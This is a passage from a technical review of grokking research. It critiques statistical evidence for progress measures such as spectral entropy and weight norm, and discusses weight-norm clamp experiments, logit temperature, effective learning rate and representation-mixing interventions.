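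The p-value is far too small because its calculation treats successive checkpoints as independent. A network changes little in the 100 steps between checkpoints, so each checkpoint mostly repeats the one before it. The table of results lists 713 checkpoints, although the text gives 1,313. Combining the table's five correlations as if all 713 were independent gives a p-value just below 10⁻¹⁶⁸, which matches the published figure.

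Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. A common approximation for the correlation between two series is

n_eff = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab),

where *a* and *b* are the correlations of each series with its own value one checkpoint earlier. The first network has 123 checkpoints and a correlation of −0.86. If *a* and *b* were both 0.95, those checkpoints would be worth about six independent observations, and the p-value would rise from below 10⁻³⁵ to about 0.03. Even this is too generous, because the formula assumes that both series fluctuate around a fixed level, while these drift for the whole run. It is safer to count the five networks as five observations.

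The same problem affects the paper's correlation of −0.248 between entropy and the weight norm. Its p-value of 4 × 10⁻²³ is about what 1,556 independent checkpoints would give. The stated 95% interval, −0.049 to 0.050, doesn't contain the estimate and appears to be the range that chance would produce if the true correlation were zero.

Researchers can reduce the effect of elapsed time by correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next, or by comparing different networks at the same step. Across the five networks in the table, the correlation between entropy and alignment at grokking is −0.48. With so few networks, this is compatible with a strong relationship or with none.

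#### A swap test

Researchers can check whether a measure adds information beyond elapsed time by testing its forecasts across runs. They train several networks with the same settings but different random seeds. At a fixed step, they forecast each network's grokking time from its own measure, then score each forecast against that network's actual grokking time and against the other networks' times.

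Suppose one network groks at step 10,000 and another at step 20,000. If the measure predicts step 15,000 for both, each forecast misses by 5,000 steps, even if the two forecasts are swapped. The measure is then no more informative than the average grokking time. If it instead predicts 11,000 for the first network and 18,000 for the second, the forecasts miss by 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Swapping them increases the errors to 9,000 and 8,000 steps, so the measure contains information about the individual networks.

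This test also gives a p-value that doesn't depend on the number of checkpoints. Five forecasts can be matched with five grokking times in 120 ways. If the correct matching has the smallest error, the p-value is 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. All the runs need the same settings, since otherwise the measure could pass the test just by reflecting each run's weight decay. The forecasts must also be made at a step before any of the networks groks.

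In the entropy paper, Truong and colleagues made forecasts for runs left out of the fit, but they did not check whether entropy from another run would have given equally accurate forecasts, so this question remains open. They could run the swap test on their ten main runs without training new models.

### Architecture

Architecture can also affect both a measure and the grokking time. In the entropy paper, the MLP that never grokked ended with much lower entropy than the transformers that did, so pooling these networks would make low entropy look like a sign of failure to grok. The MLP's entropy also collapsed without the Fourier structure that usually accompanies the collapse in the transformers. Its Fourier alignment never rose above about 0.05, which weakens the proposed link between entropy and Fourier structure.

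Some apparent effects of architecture come from other settings. Truong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Manir and Rupa that varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on modular addition. With matched training settings, the difference in delay between transformers and MLPs shrank to a factor of 1.11. ReLU and GELU networks grokked at the same norm, even though one took 6.9 times as long as the other. The norm comparison used only one seed per configuration.

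### Grokking while the norm rises

If the link between norm and grokking depends on weight decay, it should weaken when researchers turn weight decay off or replace it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) disables weight decay to see how the norm changes under the optimizer alone. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, reports grokking at norms outside the range that the weight-norm account predicts. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, networks trained on handwritten digits and movie reviews grokked even without weight decay and while their norms were rising. Golechha concludes that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it. The results show that grokking doesn't require a falling norm, but they leave open whether those networks would have grokked sooner with smaller weights.

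Turning off weight decay may not remove every shared cause. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work on the slingshot mechanism, an optimization anomaly that can lead to grokking without explicit regularization and may act as implicit regularization.

#### Other penalties

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. An L1 penalty penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and favors solutions with many zeros. A nuclear-norm penalty penalizes the sum of the singular values and favors low rank. They trained an MLP on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. Both penalties produced grokking, as weight decay did, and weaker penalties led to longer delays before generalization. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm of the weights rose even though the network generalized.

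They also prove that other penalties can cause the same slow drift as weight decay. Once the network fits the training data, a small penalty moves the weights toward a solution it favors. This takes on the order of 1/(αβ) steps, where α is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. If that solution generalizes, the network groks. The result requires certain conditions on the training loss at the start of training.

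Whichever property researchers penalize will probably look like an indicator of generalization. An L1 penalty lowers the sum of absolute weights as the network approaches the general solution, and a nuclear-norm penalty lowers the sum of singular values. Someone who studied only networks trained with weight decay would see the weight norm fall and might conclude that the norm has a special role in grokking.

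The formula also gives a baseline that can be computed before training. It predicts that a tenfold change in learning rate changes the delay tenfold, which is not far from the sevenfold change that Truong and colleagues found at a weight decay of 3.

Notsawo and colleagues also found cases where the norm fell without real generalization. One of their tasks is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fits the measurements early and finds the correct list much later. With weight decay alone, the model favors the list with the smallest norm that fits the measurements, which is generally wrong because it spreads small values over many entries. When they started from large weights, the test error still dropped abruptly as the norm fell, but the model never found the correct list, so the falling norm would have been a false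 indicator of generalization.

#### Models simple enough to solve

Researchers can derive the delay exactly, or nearly so, in some simple models. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, study a linear "student" that learns to copy a linear "teacher" from random inputs. Their basic version has no weight decay. The delay between high training accuracy and high test accuracy depends mainly on *r*, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When *r* is below 1, the delay is approximately

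−log(1 − √r) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With a learning rate η of 0.01, this gives about 41 steps for *r* = 0.1, 716 steps for *r* = 0.5 and 56,000 steps for *r* = 0.9. When examples are scarce, they hardly vary along some input directions. Errors in those directions add little to the training loss, so the student corrects them slowly, but on test inputs they matter just as much as other errors.

The student's initial weights come from the same distribution as the teacher's weights, so the student's norm is about the same after training as before. Grokking in this model therefore happens without a lasting fall in the norm. It may also happen without the sudden discovery of a solution. As in the linear model of Miller and colleagues, accuracy is the share of predictions whose error is below a fixed threshold, and Levi and colleagues describe the jump in accuracy as an artifact of that measure. They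 don't present their model as a general theory of grokking.

In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, stronger weight decay *lengthens* the delay. With fewer irrelevant features than training examples, the time to reach a target test accuracy is approximately

T = [1 / (2ερ(1 − β))] · log[(1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ))].

ε is the strength of the useful feature, and ρ is 1 minus the ratio of irrelevant features to training examples. The rescaled weight decay β is λ/(ερ). The model's weight on the useful feature starts at θ₀ and must reach δ to meet the accuracy target. The table uses 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features, ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.01 and a target of 95%, which makes δ about 0.83. Time is in the units of the continuous training process.

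| Weight decay λ | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,100 |
| 0.0001 | 3,900 |
| 0.00015 | 4,800 |
| 0.0002 | Never |

The norm also rises, whereas in the usual account it falls. Without weight decay, the model's total norm grows from about 3.3, after early fitting with the irrelevant features, to about 12.9 when test accuracy reaches 95%. Because the useful feature is weak, the model needs large weights to rely on it. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay speeds up grokking because the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one. Here it needs larger weights, so it makes sense that weight decay slows grokking.

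The weights on the irrelevant features shrink nearly to zero in the same run, even without weight decay. The total norm still rises, so the trend a researcher sees depends on which weights they track.

### When the norm sets the scale of the outputs

Truong and colleagues accept that the weight norm doesn't always matter, but argue that it controls the time to grok when it sets the scale of the network's outputs. In a network with three weight matrices, ReLU units and no biases or normalization, doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by eight. If LayerNorm follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights leaves the normalized activations almost unchanged, so the norm of those weights has little effect on the network's outputs.

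Their measurements on a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm fit this view. Across training fractions, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% (standard deviation divided by mean), while the norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, varied by only 3–5%. No normalization follows that matrix, so its norm still affects the scale of the logits.

This explains why the total norm can be a poor guide in networks with LayerNorm, but it doesn't explain all the exceptions. The MLP of Notsawo and colleagues has no normalization, so its norm affects the scale of its outputs, yet the norm rose while the network generalized. Truong and colleagues treat penalties on properties other than the norm as a separate exception, and suggest that a task with many general solutions of different sizes may not have one characteristic norm. With that many exceptions, the theory is only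 useful if researchers can predict which norm should matter in a new network.

We would also expect a stable norm at grokking if weight decay determined the norm and affected grokking through another mechanism. To decide between these explanations, we need experiments that hold the norm fixed while leaving weight decay on.

### Testing a measure across settings

Researchers faced a similar problem with measures meant to predict how well a trained network generalizes. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. They systematically varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size, depth, width and weight decay, and trained the networks to the same training loss so that differences in fit to the training data would not distort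 the comparison.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Because one influential setting could produce a high score over all pairs, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores across settings. They also tested how much information a measure gave about generalization once the settings were known. Measures of sharpness, which describe how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

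Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that even these averages can hide failures. A measure that explains generalization should work whichever setting changes, so they looked at each measure's worst performance as well as its average. They also gave little weight to pairs whose difference in generalization could be noise. Some measures did well on average, but none did better than chance in its worst case.

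An invented example shows what these methods add. Suppose a researcher trains nine networks, one for each combination of three weight decays (0.3, 1 and 3) and three learning rates (0.001, 0.002 and 0.004). Grokking time is inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay, and a complexity measure depends only on weight decay. The measure correctly ranks 25 of the 27 pairs with different weight decays, which gives it a score of 0.85 even though it contains no information beyond the weight decay the researcher chose. Its score is 1 among networks that differ only in weight decay, but 0 among those that differ only in learning rate, because it is the same for all of them. The average is 0.5, and the worst case is 0.

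To apply this to grokking, researchers could vary weight decay, learning rate, architecture and the share of data used for training, with several seeds for each combination. They would record the measure before any network groks, then check how well it ranks the grokking times of networks that differ in one respect. Censored runs, which end before the network groks, can still be useful. If one network groks at step 8,000 and another has not grokked by step 50,000, their order is known. Only pairs in which neither network groks have to be left out.

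By step 2,000, a network with a higher learning rate has usually moved further through training, so almost any measure that drifts over time could rank the learning rates correctly. Comparing networks at the same accumulated decay instead of at the same step would reduce this problem, but it assumes that weight decay determines how fast training progresses.

Pairs of runs that differ only in their random seed are the strictest test. They share the same weight decay, learning rate, architecture and elapsed training, so a measure that correctly ranks their grokking times must contain information about the individual networks. The measure could still be a by-product of whatever makes one seed grok sooner than another, but it would be useful for forecasting.

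## Holding the measure fixed: experiments on the weight norm

To find out whether a measure affects when a network groks, or is only a by-product of something that does, researchers have to set its value themselves and see whether the grokking time changes.

The weight norm is the easiest complexity measure to set. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 multiplies the norm by 0.9 and leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. No operation this simple sets a network's spectral entropy or description length.

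### The clamp

In their weight-norm paper, Truong and colleagues first trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 without constraining the norm, using 40% of the table as training data and a weight decay of 1. The norm was 54.6 when test accuracy reached 90%, and they call this value the critical norm. They then trained the networks again with a clamp: from a fixed step between memorization and grokking, they rescaled the weight matrices after every update so that the norm equaled ρ times the critical norm. With ρ = 1.15, the target is 62.8, so if an update left the norm at 63.0, the clamp would shrink every weight by about 0.3%.

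They tested four values of ρ at four learning rates, with 16 seeds for each combination and a limit of 30,000 steps. Each seed had the same initial weights and training examples in every condition, so its runs at the same learning rate were identical until the clamp began, and only the clamp could make them differ afterward.

Weight decay stayed on in the clamped runs but had almost no effect. AdamW's weight decay shrinks all the weights in these matrices by the same factor, which changes their norm but not their proportions, and the clamp immediately restores the norm. Its only remaining effect is to make each loss-driven update about 0.1% larger relative to the weights.

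This also narrows the question about shared causes. If weight decay changes only the norm at each step, it can affect grokking time only through how the norm changes over training. This argument requires decay to apply to every weight included in the norm, and it fails for an ordinary L2 penalty under Adam because Adam rescales the penalty differently for each weight. It also doesn't explain how the norm affects grokking time.

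### Grokking times at a fixed norm

The networks grokked at every clamped norm, except for a few at the highest norm that reached the step limit before grokking. The table gives the median grokking times.

| ρ | Norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
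| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Truong and colleagues describe the relationship as exponential, with T_grok proportional to e^(αρ). At a learning rate of 0.001, the medians at ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15 give

α = ln(13,426 / 1,492) / (1.15 − 0.85) ≈ 7.3.

Raising the norm by 1% of its critical value therefore adds about 7.6% to the grokking time. The same curve predicts about 4,480 steps at ρ = 1.00, reasonably close to the 4,077 observed. A finer sweep of nine norms from ρ = 0.85 to 1.25 gave an exponent of 7.64, and experiments with four moduli from 41 to 71 gave a shared exponent of about 7.5.

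The curve fails at ρ = 1.30, where it predicts about 40,300 steps but the median was 27,925. It also fits less well at high learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.008, going from ρ = 0.85 to 1.00 roughly doubles the grokking time, while going from 1.00 to 1.15 multiplies it by more than six. Truong and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 at each learning rate, but an exponential fitted to the three medians at 0.008 has an R² of only about 0.945.

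There is a lower limit too. On addition modulo 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 memorized the training data but did not grok within the budget. Truong and colleagues suggest that the weights were too small to form the general solution efficiently.

### Is it the norm or the clamping?

Networks clamped at their natural norm (ρ = 1.00) went through the same rescaling as the other clamped networks, but grokked in about the same time as networks without a clamp. Truong and colleagues cite these runs as evidence that rescaling the weights thousands of times does not by itself slow training.

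The follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, contains a stronger test. Truong trained each network freely to step 800, after memorization, and copied it into four runs. One continued freely. The clamp held the others at their current norm, at 1.15 times that norm, or at that norm divided by 1.15. These are the median numbers of further steps before grokking:

| Norm after step 800 | Modulo 59 | Modulo 97 |
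|---|---|---|
| Divided by 1.15 | 1,525 | 1,338 |
| Free to fall | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Unchanged | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Multiplied by 1.15 | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The order was the same for all 12 seeds on both tasks. The three clamped runs started from the same weights and went through the same operation, so the differences between them must come from the norm at which each was held.

#### A single rescaling

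Across values of ρ from 0.70 to 1.30, rescaling the weights once changed the median grokking time by a factor of only 1.2. Holding the norm fixed changed it by a factor of 7.3 over a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15. After a single rescaling, the optimizer brings the norm back toward its usual trajectory, and the effect of starting from smaller weights faded in the same way. A null result from a brief intervention is therefore weak evidence that a measure has no effect. Researchers need to check how long the measure stayed at the value they chose.

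#### Could weaker weight decay do the same?

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the clamp does anything that changing the weight decay would not. They trained unclamped networks with weight decays from 1 to 8 and plotted the grokking time against the norm at grokking. The networks clamped below the critical norm fell on the same curve, so their speed-up looks the same as that from stronger regularization.

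The paper claims that the delay above the critical norm is different because no setting of weight decay brings a free network to norms of 63–71. The evidence for this is weak, because the comparison leaves out weight decays below 1. Elsewhere in the paper, a weight decay of 0.3 gives a norm of about 63 at grokking, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15. Adding that setting to the plot would show whether a free network with the same norm takes about as long to grok as the clamped one.

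On sparse parity, they did find that weaker weight decay reproduces the delay at high norms. They suggest that parity has general solutions of many sizes while modular addition has essentially one. But the narrower range of weight decays could also explain why the two tasks seem to differ.

### Delay or prevention?

At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the networks at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000. An earlier report by the group trained for at most 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. With 30,000 steps, between 12 and 16 of the 16 seeds grokked, depending on the learning rate. The exponential curve would have been a reason to doubt the earlier conclusion, since it predicts grokking at ρ = 1.30 at about step 40,000, twice the earlier limit.

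The same thing happened with a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm. At ρ = 1.15, its test accuracy leveled off below 90% within 30,000 steps, so it seemed to have failed. When Truong and colleagues trained it for longer, it grokked at a median of 73,966 steps.

Researchers can still compute a median when some runs are censored like these. If 12 of 16 seeds grok by step 30,000, the other four must be the slowest, so the median is exactly halfway between the eighth and ninth times. Leaving out the unfinished runs would put it halfway between the sixth and seventh, which is too early. If fewer than half of the seeds grok, researchers know only that the median is more than 30,000 steps. They can't compute an average unless every run finishes, and recording the unfinished runs as if they had grokked at the last step makes the average too low.

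#### Rounding errors at high norms

Truong and colleagues conclude that a high norm delays grokking without preventing it, but the follow-up casts doubt on this for the highest norms. Networks usually train in 32-bit arithmetic. When the logit of the right answer is far above the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and that example no longer contributes to the gradient. Truong repeated two of the clamped conditions in 64-bit arithmetic, which rounds much less:

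| ρ | Median grokking time, 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 12,750 | 12,160 |
| 1.25 | 25,400 | Not by step 60,000 |

At ρ = 1.25, the rounding affected 31% of the training examples in the 32-bit runs. Truong concludes that the rounding caused a spurious early transition, and the follow-up fits the exponential only up to ρ = 1.15.

Extending the exponential to ρ = 1.25 gives about 28,000 steps, but the 64-bit runs would have needed more than twice that to grok, if they ever did. So the flattening of the curve at high norms may be a rounding artifact, and with more exact arithmetic the curve may bend upward instead. The median of 27,925 steps at ρ = 1.30, a still higher norm, probably depends on rounding too. The evidence for a delay is good up to ρ = 1.15. Above that, a budget of 60,000 steps leaves the same uncertainty as the earlier budget of 20,000.

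Rounding may also have affected the copied networks with the raised norm. Judging by how long the unchanged copies took on addition modulo 59, the raised norm was about 68, roughly the norm at ρ = 1.25. The comparison between the unchanged and lowered norms is more reliable, because both lie in the range where rounding had no effect.

### What the norm acts through

The clamp also changes the logits, because larger weights produce larger logits. Raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 increased the size of the logits at grokking by 44% on addition modulo 59.

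To separate the two, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. This shrinks the logits used in the loss without changing the weights. With the norm held at ρ = 1.15, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 cut the grokking time from 12,600 steps to 3,450, slightly below the 3,675 steps at ρ = 1.00. Bringing the logits back to their usual size undid 83% of the delay on addition modulo 59 and 89% on addition modulo 97. Memorization took about 200 steps throughout, so the higher temperature did not speed up all of training.

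Most of the delay therefore comes from the logits, at least under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With a squared-error loss, the targets fix the size of the outputs, so the temperature can hardly change it. Raising the norm to ρ = 1.15 still slowed grokking under this loss, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. Truong does not identify the cause of the remaining slowdown.

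#### Normalization and architecture

If the norm matters mainly by setting the scale of the logits, it should matter less in models where normalization breaks that link. In the attention model with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues clamped one group of weights at a time. This changed the grokking time by at most a factor of about two, and the choice of group made little difference.

Without LayerNorm, the effect was stronger than in the two-layer network. The critical norm was about 37, and the median grokking times were 718 steps at ρ = 0.85, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. These times span a 103-fold range and give an exponent of about 15.4, twice that of the two-layer network. An attention model has more matrices that multiply together, so the same increase in norm may raise its logits more, though nobody has tested this explanation.

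The follow-up repeated part of this experiment and found much shorter times, 1,238 steps at ρ = 1.00 and 16,112 at 1.15. But the ratio of the two times was similar, 13 compared with 11 in the original experiment. The relative effect of the norm may therefore carry over better between experiments than the number of steps. Logits in this model can exceed 1,000, so its results at high norms also need checking in 64-bit arithmetic.

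### The effective learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that the weight norm matters because it determines how much each update changes the network. Adam's updates are roughly the same size however large the gradient is. An update of length 0.1 changes weights with a norm of 50 by 0.2%, but weights with a norm of 100 by 0.1%. Adam's effective learning rate is therefore the learning rate divided by the norm. If a network's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, doubling the norm has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

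They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117 for a million steps, with 20% of the table as training data. In one set of runs, they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm. Without LayerNorm, these networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while networks whose norm could change needed strong weight decay to do so. In other runs, they started with a learning rate too low for grokking and raised it later. Raising it to 0.01 produced grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

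The rescaling experiment shows that larger relative updates can bring on generalization and that generalization does not require the norm to fall. But holding the norm near its original value also keeps the logits from growing, so the experiment can't separate the effective learning rate from the size of the logits as causes.

Truong and colleagues reply that in their experiment the grokking time varied about 19-fold with the norm, but only about twofold over an eightfold range of learning rates. In their table, networks at ρ = 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times as high as those at ρ = 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001, yet they took 11 times as long to grok. Lowering ρ from 1.30 to 0.85 raises the effective learning rate by 53%, which would shorten the grokking time by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, judging by how it changes along each row of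 the table.

The temperature experiment supports the same conclusion. Its runs had the same learning rate and norm, and therefore the same effective learning rate, but the grokking time still changed by a factor of 3.7. So in networks without normalization, the effective learning rate explains only a small part of the norm's effect.

The effective learning rate may explain much more in networks with normalization, but when Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm, networks with a fixed weight norm failed to generalize even though their effective learning rate was high. They attribute this to LayerNorm making the inputs to attention too large, which concentrates attention on a few positions and makes it hard to train. An ordinary network can compensate by shrinking the matrices involved, but rescaling the weights to a fixed norm prevents this. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters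 restored generalization. If a normalized network fails to grok when its norm is clamped, the cause may therefore be a side effect of this kind.

### Networks with the same norm that grok at different times

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) report that networks with the same weight norm can generalize at different times, so the norm alone does not determine the timing. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed the 60% of weights with the smallest final values, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. When they trained this sparse network again, its test accuracy rose almost as soon as its training accuracy. Full networks with their initial weights scaled down to the same norm took much longer to generalize. Equally sparse networks pruned by other methods did not generalize faster either, so the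 choice of connections must have mattered.

However, Minegishi and colleagues matched the norm only at the start. The experiments by Truong and colleagues suggest that the effect of the starting norm soon fades, so the sparse and full networks may have trained at different norms for most of the run. Clamping both networks at the same norm would settle this. Minegishi and colleagues also chose the connections from a network that had already generalized, and connections chosen before that point did not lead to full generalization. The method therefore gives no advance warning of generalization in a new run.

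*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) compares networks whose weight norms were matched throughout training. Howe trained one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, adding a loss term that draws together the internal representations of examples with the same answer. The term also raised the weight norm from about 50 to 105–150, and 22 of 30 networks generalized within 50,000 epochs. Howe then trained 15 networks without the term but forced their norm to follow the same course, and none generalized. All ten ordinary networks generalized, at a median of 19,950 epochs.

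Forcing a high norm on ordinary training prevented generalization within the budget, as the clamp experiments would predict, and the logits grew to around 10,000. But other networks generalized at the same norms, so the norm does not determine the timing by itself. The extra term kept the logits small, which fits the explanation based on logit size. But small logits were not enough for generalization. A version that grouped the training examples at random also kept the logits small, and none of its 20 runs generalized.

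Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), varied the clamped norm. In ordinary training, each increase of 10 in the norm multiplied the grokking time by at least 31. The exact factor is unknown because the networks at high norms never finished. This result is broadly consistent with the attention model of Truong and colleagues, whose exponent implies a factor of about 65. With the extra term, the factor was 1.22. The delay caused by a high norm can therefore almost disappear when something else in training pushes the network toward a suitable representation.

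### Why no norm can serve as an alarm level

Manir and Rupa, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), found similar weight norms at grokking in five networks and interpreted this as a threshold below which the general solution becomes accessible. But the networks of Truong and colleagues grokked at norms of 46.4, 54.6, 62.8 and 71.0, depending only on where the clamp held them. A fixed threshold would therefore have been an unreliable signal of grokking in these experiments. With the threshold set at 55, the signal would have come as soon as the clamp began at ρ = 0.85 and never at ρ = 1.15, although the networks grokked in both cases.

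A relative threshold has the same problem. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) conjectures that grokking occurs when the norm has fallen to 30–50% of its value at memorization, but in a clamped network that ratio is the same before and after grokking. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi trained networks without weight decay that grokked while their norms kept rising. The Hyperball optimizer, described in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026), returns the norm of a weight matrix to its initial value after every step, so that norm can't indicate when the network groks.

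Logit size would not be a better signal of grokking than the weight norm, even though it is closer to the cause. Across the norms and temperatures in Truong's follow-up, logit size at grokking on addition modulo 59 ranged from 16 to 34, so no single value marked the transition. Larger logits went with later grokking.

The clamp results suggest that the norm could be used to estimate how fast a network is progressing toward grokking. If a network needs 4,000 steps to grok at one norm and 12,000 at another, each step might count as 1/4,000 of the required progress at the first norm and 1/12,000 at the second. The network would be forecast to grok when these fractions sum to 1. On addition modulo 59, the copied networks whose norm could fall took 4,225 further steps, which is between the 1,525 at the lowered norm and the 7,200 at the unchanged one, as this method would predict. Nobody has tested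 whether progress at different norms adds up like this. The method would also first need clamped runs on the same task and architecture, and its forecasts would have to be more accurate than simply using the median grokking time of earlier free runs.

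## Interventions that change more than the measure

Experimenters can change spectral entropy, the commutator defect or frequency synchronization only by changing something else, and that change may affect grokking in other ways.

### What to compare

A drug that lowers fever might slow patients' recovery because fever helps to fight the infection, or because the drug is toxic. Doctors could tell these apart with another drug that is just as toxic but leaves the fever alone. Experiments on grokking need the same kind of control, along with three other comparisons:

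1. Move the measure and leave the driver, such as weight decay, unchanged. If the grokking time changes, either the measure or a side effect of moving it is responsible.
2. Change the driver and hold the measure to its usual course. Any effect that remains must reach the grokking time by another route.
3. Disturb training equally in a way that leaves the measure alone. If this delays grokking just as much, the disturbance is enough to explain the delay.
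4. Repeat the intervention at several strengths, to see how the effect changes with the dose.

A change in a measure is necessary for grokking if networks never grok without it. It is sufficient if producing it makes a network grok when it otherwise would not. An effect is specific if it results from changing the measure rather than from disturbing the network in general.

A factor that is necessary for grokking in one setting may not be necessary in another. Regularization was necessary in the networks of Nanda and colleagues but not in the model of Gning and Dohmatob. An intervention that delays grokking without preventing it shows that the factor it changes affects the timing of grokking, but not that the factor is necessary.

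Testing only two doses can be misleading. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10 with different amounts of weight decay. The share of runs that grokked was 20% at a weight decay of 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. Someone who tried only 0 and 1 would have concluded that weight decay prevents grokking. The sweep was also a positive control. It showed that the experiment could detect a change in the share of runs that grokked, so a null result from another intervention could be interpreted as a real absence of effect.

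### Mixing the representations

In their entropy paper, Truong and colleagues tried to stop spectral entropy from falling while leaving weight decay unchanged. At every step, before computing the loss, they replaced each example's final activations *z* with 0.9*z* + 0.1*z*′, where *z*′ came from another example in the batch. Each example kept its own label. In further runs, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed the same course as in ordinary training.

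| Condition | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 10 of 10 | 14,360 | |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 | 5,060 |
| Mixing with the norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 | 8,304 |

The paper gives the delay from mixing alone as 5,020 steps, which doesn't quite match its averages. The evidence for that delay is weak, since its p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The result with matched norms is much stronger, with a p-value of 0.00005. Its average also leaves out the two runs that had not grokked by step 50,000. Counting them as if they had grokked at that step raises the delay to more than 10,000 steps, which is still a lower limit.

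Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse, not the norm, is the primary driver of the delay. In the matched runs, mixing delayed grokking even when the norm followed its usual course, so a change in the norm can't explain that delay. This supports their conclusion about the norm, but it doesn't show that entropy is responsible.

Mixing has almost no direct effect on entropy. If the examples are paired at random, mixing multiplies the variance along every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves each direction's share of the variance unchanged. Entropy depends only on those shares, so any difference in entropy between the mixed and ordinary runs must come from how the networks learned under mixing. A network that learns more slowly would probably also have higher entropy at a given step, so the late fall in entropy could be a result of slower learning rather than its cause.

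Mixing directly corrupts the learning signal. Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 10 and every other answer a logit of 0. If the output layer is linear, mixing lowers the right answer's logit to 9 and raises the logit of the other example's answer to 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. Training also pushes *z*′ toward a label that is usually wrong for it. The experiment had no equally disruptive control, such as logit noise that slows memorization by the same amount. If that noise delayed grokking while entropy fell on schedule, entropy would not be needed to explain the delay under mixing.

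The experiment also used only one dose, 10%. With doses of 5% and 20%, researchers could check whether the delay in grokking tracks the delay in entropy or the damage to the training signal.

One result suggests that grokking doesn't require entropy to fall below the threshold of 0.609. According to a caption in the paper, mixing kept entropy from falling that low, yet all ten mixed runs grokked. However, the plot shows averages, so some of the runs may have crossed the threshold.

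Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have had side effects they did not measure, including changes to the gradients, AdamW's running averages and attention. They call these plausible confounders they have not eliminated. They replaced "causal" with "interventional" in the title, but in one proposition they still call entropy collapse the primary causal driver of generalization.

#### Can entropy and the norm both matter?

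Two months later, the same group concluded that the weight norm sets the grokking timescale. The two sets of experimental results are compatible. The mixing experiment showed that something other than the norm could delay grokking, but it could not show how much the norm matters because it kept the norm on its usual course. Changing the norm in the clamp experiments had a large effect, but those experiments did not test whether entropy could also have an effect at a fixed norm.

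The stronger conclusions are harder to reconcile. Entropy could be the primary driver in a network where the norm sets the timescale only if the norm acted largely through entropy. Researchers could check this by recording entropy in the clamped networks. If a higher norm delayed grokking by 9,000 steps but did not delay the fall in entropy, entropy collapse could not explain the delay. If entropy also fell 9,000 steps later, the norm might act through entropy, or entropy might only track the network's progress. For now, the mixing experiment shows only that corrupting the representation slows grokking at a given norm.

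### Projecting gradients and kicking weights

Xu used more controls in experiments related to the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Xu first recorded how the attention weights moved during a training run on modular arithmetic and found 16 directions that captured much of this movement. In new runs, from step 500 onward, Xu kept the part of the gradient along these directions and multiplied the rest by 1 − *s*.

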